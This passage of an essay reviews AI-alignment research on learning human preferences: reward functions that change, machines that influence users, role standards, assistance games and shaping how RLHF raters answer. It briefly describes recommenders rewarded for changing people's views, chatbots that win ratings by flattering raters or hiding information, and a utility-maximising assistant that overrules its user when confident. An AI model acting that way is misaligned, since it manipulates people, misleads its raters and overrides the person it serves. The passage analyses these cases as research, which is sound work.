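They suggest giving the machine incomplete preferences. It would rank any two ways of handling the same sequence of requests, but have no preference between outcomes that follow from different sequences. It would then do each shop as well as it could and gain nothing by changing what she asks for. They admit it is still unclear how to build such a machine at scale.

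A defender of utility functions can regard each task's reward as a slice of one larger function, with the rest of the person's life held fixed. Suppose a woman pays €20 to save an hour on the train, and the machine then offers to hire someone for €15 to spend an hour with her grandmother in her place. If the defender replies that the two hours are different goods, then the machine learned nothing from the train purchase about how she values an hour with her grandmother, which is Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' practical point.

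The two views still predict different things. If one function covers her whole life, a pay cut should make money more valuable to her everywhere, so she should become less willing to pay for saved time on trains, in shops and at home. Separate task rewards don't imply that these changes would happen together. A learner that had records of her spending before and after a pay cut could check whether they did.

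### Which version of a person counts

Hunger changes what a person wants only temporarily, but other changes last, and a machine can cause them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a person by a mental state θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates things, including her beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the machine's actions can change θ.

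In their main example, a machine can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the machine stops, he goes back to his old self. Suppose it considers showing him one at each of three steps, and that showing him nothing is worth 0. The right decision depends on whose ratings count:

| Whose ratings count | Total for three showings | What the machine does | Main weakness |
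|---|---|---|---|
| The man at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Shows them | Rewards the machine for changing him |
| The man at the end | 300 | Shows them | Ignores what he wanted before |
| The man at the start | −300 | Leaves him alone | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
| The man as he would have been without the machine | −300 | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping him improve on that |
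| Every possible version, all of whom must agree | −300 and 300 | Leaves him alone | Often allows the machine to do nothing at all |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find flaws in all of them. They argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to the first row. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings comes closest to the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and the chatbot can get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Making a machine plan only one step ahead doesn't reliably help, since clickbait gets clicks immediately.

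Someone who believes in a single utility function can accept that tastes change and count the new tastes as part of the outcome. The man's utility function would then assign a low value to a life in which he happily believes conspiracy theories. But Carroll and colleagues point out that adding θ to the description of the world doesn't determine who should evaluate that world.

Their example of Derek, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, shows the difficulty. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but once he became one he would hate it. A believer could tell Derek all this and help him if he still wanted to write. A machine that followed this advice would keep encouraging him, even though the later Derek, who knows just as much, rates every step of his new life at −10. Each Derek may have a perfectly good utility function, and utility theory gives no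 reason to prefer the earlier one. Carroll and colleagues find some comfort in how people without a theory of changing selves generally manage to help one another acceptably.

### The standards of a role

Another of Carroll's examples is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, but later tells it to disregard that and order fast food. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that when a person's preferences conflict over time, the machine should follow the standards of its role, in this case a good assistant. They want the people affected to negotiate those standards. Under such standards, an assistant might remind Alice of her earlier request and place the order if she confirms it.

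Standards that other people agree on could serve Alice badly. A polite reminder may suit most customers but be useless to someone with an eating disorder, and a company could push for standards that help its sales.

A utility maximiser could arrive at the same standard. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice would be better off if it refused, and the right decision is worth 1 to her and the wrong one 0. Refusing is then worth 0.7 and ordering 0.3. If being overruled by a machine also makes her worse off by 0.5, refusing is worth only 0.2, so the machine should place the order. A believer in a single reward can thus accept the standard as a good rule for a machine that might be wrong. But if the machine were 95% sure, refusing would be worth 0.45 and ordering 0.05, so the believer's machine would overrule her, while a machine that followed the standard would still place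 the order.

Edelman and colleagues want models of people's reasons as part of what they call thick models of value. Thick models also restrict what can count as a value, to separate love or responsibility from addictions and passing fads. Contractualist models of moral judgement are one example. Edelman and colleagues also criticise the common practice of describing values to a language model in plain text, because vague principles need constant patching for new cases. They would like an assistant to notice that a person who asks about her health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

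Proponents of thick models face the same objection they raise against Bernheim and Rangel's kind of correction, since someone has to decide what counts as a value. Suppose a man scrolls through social media for two hours every night to keep up with friends abroad. A learner that looked only at his choices would conclude that he loves scrolling. A thick model might count friendship as the value and scrolling as a poor way to serve it. A utility function could give the same result if it included a feature for messages exchanged with friends and put no weight on scrolling. But its designer would still need to know that friendship was the feature to add, and the man might say that he enjoys the scrolling as well.

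### Helping without knowing the goal

A machine may be able to help someone without working out what she wants. *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026) studies a helper that sees only the person's actions. On a poster about the work, Isa gives the example of a motorised exoskeleton whose wearer adapts her walk to use less energy. The machine can't measure her energy use directly.

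The helper commits to a rule for responding to her movements, waits while she adapts, and then repeats this with a different rule, starting from the point she has reached. Suppose x is her stride, u is the motor's push, and her hidden cost is (x − 1)² + (u − 2)². They start at x = 0 and u = 0, where the cost is 5. In the first round the motor matches her, so u = x. She does best at x = 1.5, where the cost is 0.5. In the second round the motor pushes less when she strides further, with u = 3 − x. She does best at x = 1, which makes u = 2 and the cost 0, so the helper has found the ideal push without learning the formula.

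Isa and colleagues prove that such a method converges if the cost is smooth and has no points where a person could get stuck before reaching the best one, and they tested it with 80 people. The method doesn't infer the utility function but depends entirely on one existing, so someone who believes people have utility functions can accept it without reservation. Someone who thinks values depend on context will ask what happens when the wearer gets tired and her cost changes between rounds. Habit would also be a problem, because if she always keeps the same stride, x never changes, and under these rules neither does the push.

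*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows the person's preferences to differ from round to round. The assistant sees her action and the reward they both receive, but never her preferences. The main model assumes that all the preferences are set before the first round. If an adversary can choose them in response to earlier play, there are fundamental limits on how well any assistant can learn to help. The man who saw the conspiracy theories falls outside the main model because the machine's own actions changed his preferences, even though no adversary chose them.

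*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proposes instead that a machine should increase the person's influence over what happens next. The paper measures this influence by how much an observer can learn about her future from her present action. Suppose she opens the chocolate cupboard on half of her evenings and eats chocolate on exactly those evenings. Seeing whether she opens it gives the observer ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of information about whether she will eat chocolate. If the machine locks the cupboard, this falls to 0.

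The paper proves that more influence leads to more reward on average for someone who follows the Boltzmann rule, assuming she is equally likely to have any goal. A believer can accept that increasing her influence is a reasonable policy for a machine that knows nothing about her. But the shopper who avoids the sweets aisle may want the cupboard locked. Her choices suggest that less influence over this evening would be better for her, and a machine that pursued only influence would treat the lock as a loss.

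### Changing the answers

Engineers can also leave the learning algorithm as it is and change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a simple driving game. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose two clips both start six moves from the goal. One shows three moves straight towards it, for −3 points. The other shows a three-move detour that collects a coin, for −2 points, but ends seven moves from the goal.

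A rater who adds up the points in each clip prefers the detour, while one who judges the driving prefers the direct route, because it leads to a final score of 44 and the detour to at most 41. The usual algorithms assume that raters add up the points, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that people naturally come closer to judging the driving. An algorithm that assumes the wrong method will lead to wrong conclusions about what the raters prefer.

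The researchers taught everyone the scoring and then tried three ways of bringing the answers into line with a chosen method:

- Showing raters the relevant number for each clip worked for both methods. Each group had about 40 people, but an engineer who already knew those numbers would have no need of raters.
- Training people to use one method also worked, with ten people in each group. When they moved on to a new game, only those trained to add up the points still fitted their method better than untrained raters did.
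- Changing the question had small effects, with nine or ten people in each group. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" reliably moved people towards adding up the points. Asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not reliably move them towards judging the driving.

Better-fitting answers didn't always lead to better results. When the researchers trained people to add up the points in the first game, the algorithm learned rewards from them that led to worse driving than the rewards it learned from untrained raters.

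A believer in utility functions has good reason to like this approach, since it aims to change how people report their rewards and not the rewards themselves. That description fits the game, because the researchers gave people the rewards. They also left out every answer of "can't tell". Suppose a rater can't choose between a chatbot's kind answer and its more accurate one. If her employer trains her to put accuracy first, her answers will become consistent. The believer can say the training helped her express a ranking she already had, while someone who thinks people construct their preferences can say the training supplied it. To find out which, her employer could look at how she chooses between kind and accurate advice for herself, months after the job has ended. If she hesitates again, the chatbot learned her employer's ranking and not her own.
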